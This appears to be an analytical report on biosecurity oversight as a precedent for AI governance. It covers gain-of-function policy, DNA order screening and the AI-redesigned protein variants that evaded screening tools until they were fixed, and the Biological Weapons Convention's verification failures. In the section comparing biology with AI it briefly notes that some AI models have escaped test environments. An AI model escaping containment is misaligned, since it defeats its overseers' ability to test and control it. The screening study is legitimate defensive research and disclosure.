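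In December 2024 the Republican majority on a House subcommittee concluded that a laboratory accident probably caused the pandemic, while the Democrats thought a natural origin was also plausible. Neither conclusion settles whether NIH classified the Wuhan grant correctly. The two sides read the same experiment and definition but disagreed about what "enhanced" meant. NIH, which had already decided to fund the work, made the official judgement.

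A second dispute showed the limits of oversight tied to federal funding. In 2022 scientists at Boston University described an altered coronavirus in a paper that acknowledged NIH grants. NIH officials said the team should have consulted them. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and had no duty to tell NIH.

The White House and NIH were already reviewing the rules when the article *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* found substantial gaps in the 2012 and 2017 policies. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, a later review on the website of the research institute RAND, also found ambiguities in the policies up to 2024.

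### The merged policy of 2024 and its passage on computer models

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged the 2012, 2014 and 2017 rules and gave institutions a year to prepare. It divided risky research into two categories. Category 1 research had to involve a listed agent and be expected to produce a specified effect, according to Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy*. Category 2 covered pathogens that might cause a pandemic once enhanced, and those projects also went to a department-level panel. COGR, an association of research universities, complained that the policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments that need review and adds substantial burdens.

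The policy covered AI in a short passage on "in silico" research, meaning research done on a computer. It encouraged institutions to oversee work on models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen or toxin. But the passage was in a chapter on research outside the policy's scope, under a heading about voluntary guidance, so a university that ignored it would have lost no money and broken no rule. The same chapter covered organisations that receive no federal funds, so the policy would not have bound an AI company with no research grants even if the AI passage had been mandatory.

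If a scientist made a computer-designed virus in a laboratory, the policy applied to it as it would to any other experiment. The government thus regulated the laboratory work but left the design to designers' own judgment.

The 2024 policy had almost no time to work. On 5 May 2025, the day before it took effect, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. On 7 May, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that it was rescinding its instructions for applying the 2024 rules and would no longer accept applications for "dangerous gain-of-function" research.

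### The order of May 2025 and the policy of July 2026

The order ended federal funding for such research in China and other "countries of concern", and in countries with inadequate oversight. It suspended funding for such research elsewhere until a new policy was ready. According to an NIH notice of June 2025 that the University of Maine passed on to its staff, the suspension also covered unfunded collaborations. Grant holders had until 30 June to search their projects for work that met the definition. That summer NIH suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis.

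The order gave officials 120 days, until early September 2025, to write the replacement, but they took until July 2026. In the meantime, scientists had a definition and a suspension but no working procedure for getting a borderline project approved. On 23 July 2026, ASPR's web page *High Consequence Research Oversight* still carried a notice that an update would follow when the revised policy became available.

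The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* is dated 20 July 2026 and was published on 28 July. It describes itself as a shift from lists to risk. Any microorganism or biological toxin can fall under it if the research might have one of seven effects, such as making the agent more contagious or resistant to treatment, or bringing back an extinct one. A footnote adds "mirror organisms", hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven effects were already in the Fink report, twenty-two years earlier. The procedure has changed repeatedly since then.

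The lead scientist must first state in writing whether the proposed work is dangerous, potentially dangerous or neither. A university official certifies the application. If the work is potentially dangerous, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts write a risk-benefit assessment and a plan to change the experiment so that it cannot become dangerous. A single national panel then has about 90 days to make a recommendation to the funding agency. The government will not fund research that remains in the dangerous category.

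NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) accurately calls this the first explicit prohibition, but applying it depends heavily on reviewers' judgement. Research is dangerous if it has a "substantial risk" of one of the seven effects and could seriously harm society. It is potentially dangerous if experts would expect the effect with a "non-trivial likelihood", and it is neither if they think the effect possible but highly unlikely. The policy doesn't define these terms numerically. If reviewers agreed that an experiment had a 5% chance of making a virus more contagious, one might call that substantial and refuse funding, while another might send the project to the national panel. A footnote also tells reviewers to weigh the benefits of research that leads to medicines when they apply the ban.

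SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some scientists who want stricter rules also fear the vague wording will complicate them. The American Society for Microbiology objects to the breadth of the categories. It told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe laboratories and training instead of risking a ban on useful work (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Wain-Hobson welcomes the flexibility, because no list can cover everything that biologists might do. A list would have missed the SARS virus in 2002, but scientists can check a list more quickly than they can interpret a broad category.

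The new rules were not yet fully working in late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that flagged projects will stay paused until the agency's instructions and the national panel are ready. The panel was due by 18 October and the instructions by 17 November. A 17 November newsletter from the law firm Jones Day (2026) describes the July policy but mentions neither. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The old policies no longer apply, the federal ban and the pause are in force, and the process for approving borderline work is incomplete.

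### The exemption for computational research

The 2026 policy does not prohibit "purely computational" research, even if it designs new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. A university may therefore use a federal grant to build a model that designs viruses, regardless of the model's abilities, as long as it has no Chinese partner. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government chose to monitor AI in biology through a group of officials from several agencies. The group has no power to stop anything it monitors.

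The policy does not require a review when a federally funded team trains and publishes a model that predicts which changes would help a virus escape immunity. If the team then wants to make one of the predicted viruses, its leader must declare the work, and the government will probably refuse to fund it. The policy does not apply to a private company with no federal funds that downloads the model and makes the virus, and the select agent law may not apply either if the virus is new. A DNA supplier that screens orders for dangerous sequences might refuse to make the DNA.

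A reasonable argument for the exemption is that a design on a computer cannot infect anyone until a laboratory turns it into a living virus, and most models that produce such designs serve medicine. The evidence that AI makes the laboratory step easy is also weak. An analysis by SecureBio and RAND, listed by Homeland Security News Wire, found that chatbots often gave novices wrong advice in a 2025 laboratory trial. But newer models may do better, and the trial studied novices, whereas experts would gain most from a specialised design tool.

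The stronger objection is that the government has authority only over laboratory work it funds, whereas a published model can reach any laboratory in the world. The Fink committee reasoned that officials should review knowledge before it spreads. By that reasoning, they should review a dangerous model before its release.

Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers, writing in *Science* in February 2026, called on governments to restrict access to a narrow set of new and sensitive data on pathogens, much as they already restrict access to personal health records. Legitimate scientists could still use the data, but anonymous users could not download it to train a model. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the researchers, says that no expert-backed framework yet identifies which data are dangerous, so some AI developers decide for themselves what to leave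 out of training.

The proposal resembles what officials wanted in 2012, when they hoped to send the full bird flu papers only to suitable scientists but found they had no system for choosing those scientists. A government that started now would have time to build such a system before it needed one. The system could cover only data that are not yet public, because the government could not recall data already released.

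### How useful the precedent is for AI

Defenders of existing institutions have good reasons to cite this case. It answers the objection that regulators need something physical to measure, since reviewers judge a forecast of what an experiment will reveal. AI companies make a similar judgement when they test a model for dangerous abilities and decide whether to release it. The Fink report also came from specialists who saw a weakness early. The government adopted its 2012 policy after a dispute in which nobody had fallen ill. It therefore acted before a disaster, although eight years after the Fink report's warning.

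Parts of the 2026 policy would transfer fairly easily to AI. Researchers who unexpectedly find that their work may meet the policy's definition of dangerous research must stop at once and tell their university and funder within 24 hours. A similar rule could apply to a company whose model shows an unexpected ability. The penalties need more care. A scientist who fails to recognise and report such a result may lose federal funding for up to five years, so someone who notices the problem late has a reason to stay quiet, just as governments do with outbreaks.

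The forecasts are also harder to check in biology than in AI. An AI company can run its model thousands of times to see what it does. Biologists often cannot find out whether a modified virus will be more contagious without making it, so reviewers rely on argument and past experience. Tests of AI models provide better evidence, but they also carry some risk, since some models have escaped from test environments.

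Self-assessment remains the main weakness, because the person who wants the grant makes the first judgement. The national panel may randomly audit up to 25% of the statements that a project is harmless, so a scientist who makes one false statement has at least a three-in-four chance of escaping the audit. The government has also added a legal threat. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* warns institutions about the False Claims Act, under which people who lie to obtain federal money may have to repay three times the loss. The act also lets an employee sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Such lawsuits could be valuable for AI, where often only insiders know what a test showed, but they are possible only when federal money is involved.

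The biology rules' reliance on federal money is their most serious limit as a model for AI. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Universities that take federal money must now report their privately funded dangerous work every year, but companies without grants are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules. According to a footnote in the 2026 policy, stopping dangerous work at those companies would take a new law. Private companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models with private money. The government could attach conditions to its purchases of AI, but a company could decline the contract and continue its work. A regulator that copied the biology rules would cover university laboratories but not the leading developers.

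Presidents can also change these rules without Congress, which is faster than revising a treaty. But universities spent a year preparing for a policy that NIH abandoned a day after it took effect. An AI company might reasonably put off spending money to comply with a rule that the next president could cancel. Congress could make the system more durable. In 2022 it required the White House to review its policies on risky pathogen research but left the content to the president. Bills introduced in 2025 would create an independent federal review or ban funding for such research.

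The American rules are national, but the dispute that produced them was partly Dutch. In 2012 the Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his paper to *Science*, and he applied under protest. Dutch officials had a legal power over the paper that the American advisory board lacked, even though the United States had helped fund the research. The 2026 policy extends American standards abroad by denying funding to foreign laboratories that do not meet them. A foreign government can fund the same experiments itself, in which case American officials may know less about the results.

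## DNA order screening and proteins designed by AI

A private company that uses its own money to design a virus on a computer falls outside the American rules on dual-use research. But it needs DNA to make the virus. Most laboratories buy DNA from a supplier, and many suppliers have checked orders for dangerous sequences since 2009. In 2023 Microsoft researchers found that AI could be used to get past those checks, and the makers of the screening software fixed most of the problem within about a year. This is the clearest case so far of AI weakening a biosecurity safeguard and people repairing it.

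### How a supplier checks an order

To order DNA, a customer sends the supplier a sequence of nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. Before making and shipping the molecule, the supplier uses software to check the sequence against a database of known pathogens and toxins. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, the software compares both the DNA sequence and the protein it encodes, because different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. If either is similar enough to an entry in the database, an employee reviews the order.

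A match does not prove that the customer is dangerous, since vaccine developers regularly order genes from dangerous viruses. The employee has to consider who is ordering and why. For example, if a university's influenza laboratory orders a gene from the H5N1 bird flu virus, the software flags the order, the employee confirms that the laboratory exists and studies influenza, and the supplier ships the gene. If the same order comes from a new customer with a home address and no clear purpose, the supplier should refuse it and consider telling the police.

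The software can recognise only threats that resemble something already in its database, a weakness like that of the International Health Regulations before 2005.

### From an industry code to a federal condition

In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered parts of the smallpox genome by post. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* cites this as evidence of what could go wrong in an unregulated industry. Making a weapon would take much more than a fragment of a virus, but scientists had already rebuilt the polio virus from synthetic DNA in 2002.

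Several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol, which they have since updated twice (*ADAPT*, an article proposing a research programme on AI-enabled pathogens). The US health department (HHS) published its draft *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* the same year and a final version in 2010. In October 2023 it revised the guidance to include advice for customers and for makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

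All of this was voluntary. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA supplier, calls it "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money, delays orders and occasionally makes a company turn customers away, and a competitor that skips it may get the business.

The White House added some pressure in April 2024 with its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which President Biden's executive order on AI had called for six months earlier. The White House presented screening as a way to limit the misuse of AI-enabled biotechnology. Scientists with federal life-science grants would have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from suppliers that screened. The suppliers had to examine every stretch of 200 nucleotides, and from October 2026 every stretch of 50, according to compliance advice from the Johns Hopkins Center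 for Health Security (2025). But suppliers attested to their own compliance, and the framework did not cover privately funded buyers.

### The flaw and its repair

In October 2023, while preparing for a workshop on AI safety, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, worked with Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, and David Baker, a protein designer. They found that AI could redesign hazardous proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. In their first trial, on the toxin ricin, almost all of the redesigned sequences passed four suppliers' checks, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The researchers worked on computers and made none of the toxins.

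The first official Horvitz and his colleagues told was Greg McKelvey, the biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, who attended the workshop and advised them not to distribute the paper. They then followed the custom in computer security, where whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it and publishes only after they have fixed it. They brought in the industry consortium and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. The group also included three makers of screening software (Battelle, Aclid and RTX BBN Technologies) and two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies.

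In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins and ran them through four screening tools. Thousands passed undetected, according to Microsoft's page on the paper. The tools' makers changed their algorithms and tested them again, which took about ten months.

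The updated tools flagged, on average, about 97% of the variants that computer models rated most likely to work like the original protein. They flagged a smaller share of all the variants, many of which would probably have been useless to an attacker. The 97% figure therefore depends on how well the models predict which variants work.

The laboratory evidence is reassuring but limited. Researchers later made redesigned versions of harmless proteins, and the results suggested that current AI tools struggle to change a protein enough to evade the updated screening software while keeping it functional. If so, the original gap in screening was smaller than one would infer from the number of missed sequences. But results from a few harmless proteins may not apply to every toxin.

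*Science* published the study on 2 October 2025, two years after the discovery. The journal let the team withhold the sensitive data from the public. Scientists who want the data must apply to IBBIS, which considers who they are and what they plan to do with it. The researchers set up this system before publication, whereas American officials had no such system for the bird flu papers in 2012.

The restriction makes it hard for outsiders to check the detection rates, so they have to rely on a team that includes employees of the companies whose software it tested. The restriction also offers limited protection, since anyone can download protein design tools like those the team used.

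### How well the repair has held

The same group ran a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). They checked whether four screening tools could recognise short pieces of DNA encoding 5,505 redesigned versions of hazardous proteins. Two tools did so reliably down to 50 nucleotides without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many hazardous pieces and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

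This is encouraging, because the software makers had not designed the 2024 repair for such short pieces. However, the tools' scores at 50 nucleotides still varied widely, from about 0.5 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect classification. A supplier choosing software might not know that a product good at recognising natural pathogens is weaker against redesigned ones.

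Wittmann and colleagues expect all such tools to become less effective as protein design improves, because a future AI model may be able to make a working toxin that looks like nothing in a database. Current models seem largely unable to do this. The long-term remedy is software that predicts what a sequence would do, whatever it resembles, but none is ready for suppliers to use. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes starting with toxins, which are easier to predict than the many ways in which a virus causes disease. Predictions may never be reliable for very short sequences, so suppliers would also need to consider a customer's other orders.

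It is hard to estimate how much time institutions have to adapt. In April 2025 the US National Academies judged that AI tools could not design a virus from scratch. That September, scientists published the first working virus genomes written by AI. These viruses infect only bacteria, and *ADAPT* notes that they were similar enough to a natural virus for existing software to detect them.

### The government's slower repair

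The year after the software makers repaired their tools, the executive order of 5 May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the government's 2024 screening framework, but they took 18 months. The same order suspended funding for dangerous pathogen research.

It was unclear which rules applied in the meantime. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), a review on RAND's website, treats the order as having overridden the framework's requirements. But in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, dated 2 October 2026, Ram (2026) still expected suppliers to face a stricter standard on 13 October. They would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, including some that are on no government list, and the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared.

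The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, came out on 5 November 2026 and keeps the link to federal money. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, describes the main change as a move away from suppliers vouching for their own compliance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, will write the screening standards and test the software against them. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, from which grant holders must buy.

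Approved suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, check their customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. If someone finds another flaw in the screening software, a supplier could use these records to run old orders through the corrected version and find out whether anyone had already exploited the flaw.

Benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. The 2024 framework covered only the sale of these machines, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A violation can cost a researcher federal funding for up to five years and may count against the whole institution.

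*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes several specialists who welcomed the policy but doubted parts of it. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, though he was unsure that NIST would have enough money for it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried that someone could split an order among several suppliers so that none of them saw the whole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules apply only to new benchtop machines. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange the many older ones, but they do not have to.

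The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and applies in full from October 2027, almost two and a half years after the May 2025 order. Officials must then review it at least every four years, a long interval for rules about a technology that changes quickly.

### Who is still outside

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. Many suppliers have both publicly and privately funded customers and may find it simpler to screen everyone. A supplier with only privately funded customers has little reason to pay for screening.

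Members of Congress have introduced two bills to close this gap. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced one early in 2026 that would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. It would also set up a programme at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House bill dates from 31 August (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026)). Both will lapse unless Congress passes them by early January 2027, and NTI wants the new Congress to merge them. California is considering its own law, which Gammack welcomes, though he thinks a patchwork of state rules would be easy to get around.

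The bills have unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening and record-keeping (The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*). These rules would place little burden on their companies, because DNA suppliers would do most of the work and AI developers could go on releasing models as before. But Gammack and other suppliers also want the law, since it would end the advantage of competitors that skip the checks.

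Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would legally require screening across the EU, if the European Parliament and member states agree. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen in order to sell to American customers. This could work for suppliers that depend on the American market, but less well for those that sell mainly at home. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which recommends adding screening to the agenda of the two countries' AI talks.

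The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Meeting these goals would still leave gaps in coverage. If 80% of suppliers screen and the 90% figure applies to them, a randomly chosen supplier would stop a dangerous order 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). Someone who tried three suppliers would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that let the order through (1 − 0.72³), assuming that the suppliers' decisions were independent.

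Screening is more useful than this suggests if suppliers report the orders they refuse, because each attempt then also risks alerting the FBI. That makes the reporting duty in the November policy at least as important as better software. This risk also explains another of Sentinel Bio's goals, which is to keep a would-be attacker from finding out which suppliers are lax.

### Why the repair was quick

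The 2024 repair is fair evidence against the objection that AI moves too fast for existing institutions. It took ten months, whereas governments took six years to agree on the Additional Protocol and ten to revise the health regulations. But the software makers only had to improve the tool for applying a rule, not change the rule itself, much as the IAEA may adopt better instruments without asking its members for a new treaty. The government was far slower when it had to change the rules.

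The case also complicates the objection about private companies, because private control helped here. A small group of companies could agree on a repair without waiting for a legislature. The repair also suited their interests, since the flaw threatened the whole industry's reputation and no supplier would lose many customers by installing an update. Microsoft, which started the work, does not sell DNA. AI companies might cooperate just as readily to fix a flaw that embarrassed all of them, but they would find it harder to agree to delay a profitable model. The DNA industry has had similar trouble for years with companies that save money by not screening.

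It was also partly luck that, as far as anyone knows, the people who first found the flaw wanted to fix it. They had to look for it, because redesigned sequences that the software missed would have looked like ordinary orders. NIST's tests of screening software under the November policy should make finding such flaws depend less on chance. An AI regulator could copy this arrangement by paying outside specialists to attack companies' safeguards and giving the companies time to fix any flaws before anyone publishes the results.

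The supplier is the hardest part of DNA order screening to copy for other AI risks. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* points out that the risk from a designed protein arises only when someone makes it. The makers of screening software could therefore deal with the problem without changing the AI models or finding out who had downloaded them. Controls on AI chips also rely on a physical product, but they limit who can build a model and do little about its use after release. Someone who uses a model to break into a computer network doesn't need to order anything, so no company has an order to check.

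## The Biological Weapons Convention: a treaty that did not gain inspections

A government that wants a biological weapon can make the DNA in its own laboratories and so avoid any checks by suppliers. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is meant to restrain governments, but it has no inspectors. Its members spent ten years trying to add them and failed in 2001. The attempt is a useful comparison with nuclear inspections because many of the same governments made it in the same decade as the Additional Protocol and, as with the protocol, after learning that a treaty member had cheated on a huge scale.

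### A ban based on purpose

Governments that join the convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. They also promise not to make equipment for using germs or toxins as weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of biological weapons in war. The convention has had 189 members since May 2025, according to CBW Events, where the analyst Richard Guthrie reports on its meetings.

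The convention has no list of forbidden germs. Under what specialists call the "general purpose criterion", it prohibits any biological agent or toxin unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Guthrie points out in *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) that the ban therefore covers pathogens nobody has discovered yet. Governments did not give the International Health Regulations a similar breadth until 2005. The convention's scope has never needed revision, but it has always lacked a good way to get evidence of whether states comply.

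Whether a laboratory's work is legal can depend on its purpose, which an inspector cannot see. A vaccine laboratory may legally keep live anthrax to test its vaccines, but the same anthrax is illegal if the scientists want it for a bomb. The material accounts that nuclear inspectors use would not help much either, because staff could destroy a whole batch of bacteria before a visit and regrow it from one hidden vial. Governments also hesitate to let outsiders into such laboratories, partly because the work involves proprietary technology, according to an article in Georgetown Security Studies Review. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some specialists now believe true verification may be impossible.

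The negotiators of 1972 did not try to solve this problem. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and its officials thought them of little military use, so they worried less about cheating. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The only formal complaint to the Council came from Russia in 2022, over laboratories in Ukraine that had American support. The Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation.

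### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union broke the convention almost from the start. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of lessons for AI negotiators from five security agreements, describes the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which ran from 1973 to 1991. The programme employed more than 50,000 people, produced anthrax and smallpox in enormous quantities, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile.

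In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation but had no right to inspect the plant. Western governments learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Another, Ken Alibek, defected to the United States in 1992.

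Pasechnik's account led British and American specialists to tour four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, by agreement with Moscow, in a rare test of what a visit can reveal. They saw a chamber that looked built for testing explosives, and far more production capacity than the vaccine research their hosts described would need. The hosts denied having a weapons programme. The visitors left convinced that there was one but without proof, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it the following year.

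Wasil and colleagues conclude that the violation went undetected because the convention had no robust verification and relied on members to report on themselves. That is probably right, though nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's programme in the same years despite having a full inspectorate. The 1991 visits suggest that inspections have a more modest benefit. Inspecting a biological plant may not settle whether a government is cheating, but it can turn one defector's story into evidence that other governments can press the accused government to explain.

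### The protocol and its collapse

In 1991 the convention's members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was technically possible. In 1992 and 1993 the experts assessed 21 measures, including reading scientific journals, studying satellite images, interviewing staff, taking samples and leaving instruments on site. They found that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could be useful. For example, a trace of anthrax at a vaccine plant means little by itself, but it matters if the plant's declaration and purchase records don't explain it.

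The Ad Hoc Group began negotiating a binding protocol in 1995. By the spring of 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had drafted a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their defensive biological programmes, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have made announced visits to randomly selected declared sites, and investigated suspected violations if its council agreed. The design resembled the Additional Protocol, which also combined wider declarations with access to check them.

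On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. His main reason was that it would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". He also argued that visits could expose defence secrets and companies' confidential information, and that the protocol might weaken export controls.

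Most other governments, including America's European allies, were ready to continue from Tóth's draft. Its supporters argued that it would make cheating riskier, because governments would have to keep their declarations consistent and might receive visitors. They had never claimed that it would catch every violator. Inspectors had been visiting chemical plants since 1997 under rules that protected trade secrets. Some critics of Washington said that American negotiators had helped weaken the provisions on visits that it then called too weak.

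The two main American objections, that the visits were too weak and that they were too intrusive, can both be true. A visit might do some harm to an honest drug company while revealing nothing about a secret plant at an undeclared address.

Evidence from the 1990s partly supports both sides. Around 1999, an American defence agency secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada from equipment anyone could buy, and used it to grow a harmless relative of anthrax. Mahley was evidently right that such a plant would be easy to hide. But *The New York Times* revealed the project in September 2001, and critics pointed out that the United States had left it out of its annual declarations, so the project also gave other governments a reason to want visits to American sites.

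In Iraq, UN inspectors with the right to go anywhere exposed a biological weapons programme. Iraq said its plant at Al Hakam made animal feed. The inspectors traced Iraq's imports of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, and found that it had bought many tonnes more than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected the next month, it also admitted putting them into weapons. So a biological weapons programme can use materials that inspectors can count. But the inspectors needed four years, and access that Iraq accepted only because it had lost a war.

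The American refusal stopped the negotiations because the Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus. Guthrie recalls in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) that several delegations wanted to carry on without the United States. In December 2001 American officials proposed ending the group's mandate, and the review conference then under way adjourned for a year. The Additional Protocol had avoided this problem because a country that disliked it could stay out but could not prevent others from joining.

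Wasil and colleagues expect that governments will probably accept transparency in an AI agreement in proportion to the danger they perceive. The events of 2001 fit that view poorly. The anthrax letters began less than two months after Mahley's statement, and the United States was still trying to end the mandate in December. Fear of biological weapons had risen sharply, and the administration spent more on its own defences, but it still opposed the protocol.

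### Declarations and a small office

The convention's members still exchange the annual declarations they agreed on in 1986. Each government is supposed to report by 15 April on its research centres, defensive programmes, unusual outbreaks, relevant publications and vaccine plants. No one checks the reports, and in most years fewer than half of the members have sent one. The Soviet Union filed declarations in the late 1980s that did not mention Biopreparat's weapons.

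In 2006 the members created an Implementation Support Unit to collect the declarations and help run meetings. It began with three staff and gained a fourth post in 2023, while the IAEA employs about 2,500 people. The unit has no authority to question what a government tells it.

### The working group since 2022

In December 2022 the convention's ninth review conference set up a working group, open to all members, to strengthen the treaty. The *Draft final report of the Working Group* (BWC Working Group, 2025) covers seven topics, including verification, scientific advice, peaceful cooperation and help for countries that come under attack. The members allowed the group 60 working days over four years and hoped it would finish by the end of 2025.

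Delegates had agreed on about half of the text when the December 2025 session closed. The members' annual meeting, scheduled for three days that month, ended after one because Russia objected to its procedure, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025).

Progress was faster in 2026. By the end of August, delegates had agreed or provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the draft, Guthrie reports in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). This figure overstates the progress, because the agreement on each paragraph lapses if the whole text fails. The unsettled parts include economic sanctions, the funding of cooperation, and whether decisions must always be by consensus. Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States has also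 blocked some passages, and in August it questioned a reference to "legally-binding" verification measures, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

Even if adopted in full, the draft would not create inspections. It would create a scientific advisory body, a scheme for technical cooperation and a new group to discuss compliance and verification. That group would start work after the tenth review conference in 2027, thirty-six years after the members first asked experts about verification. Governments already disagree about what the group should cover. In February 2026 the United States wanted it to concentrate on the bans and the duty to destroy stocks. Others wanted verification to cover every article, including the promise to share peaceful biotechnology, which matters most to countries that have trouble importing equipment.

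The working group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the UN disarmament office's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" if delegates do not agree. Some delegates are already wondering privately whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie thinks the obvious choice would be the Geneva Protocol, which covers only the use of such weapons. The group's Brazilian chairman, Frederico Meyer, wants the 2027 conference to put any agreed measures into effect immediately, because the next conference is not due until 2032. He told the Indian news agency ANI that the biggest gap in governing biological weapons is the polarised international situation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Biggest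 gap in bioweapons governance is 'international situation'*.

### President Trump's AI verification system

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This surprised diplomats, because the United States had resisted verification for more than two decades. Fluegel reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant".

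Nobody has yet explained what the system is. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a specialist who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, notes that the passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that the White House released no plan. The American delegation submitted no working paper to the December 2025 session. It held a lunchtime event instead, and the flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised a discussion of how AI could help with verification and enforcement.

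The main speaker was Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, trace the source of an attack and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification only at the end, without connecting it to AI. Guthrie thought that sending such a senior official showed Washington was taking the matter seriously. The Trench had expected a concept paper and was much less impressed. On the same day, Russia's objections cut short the members' annual meeting, so Russia's praise for the American idea had done little for the convention.

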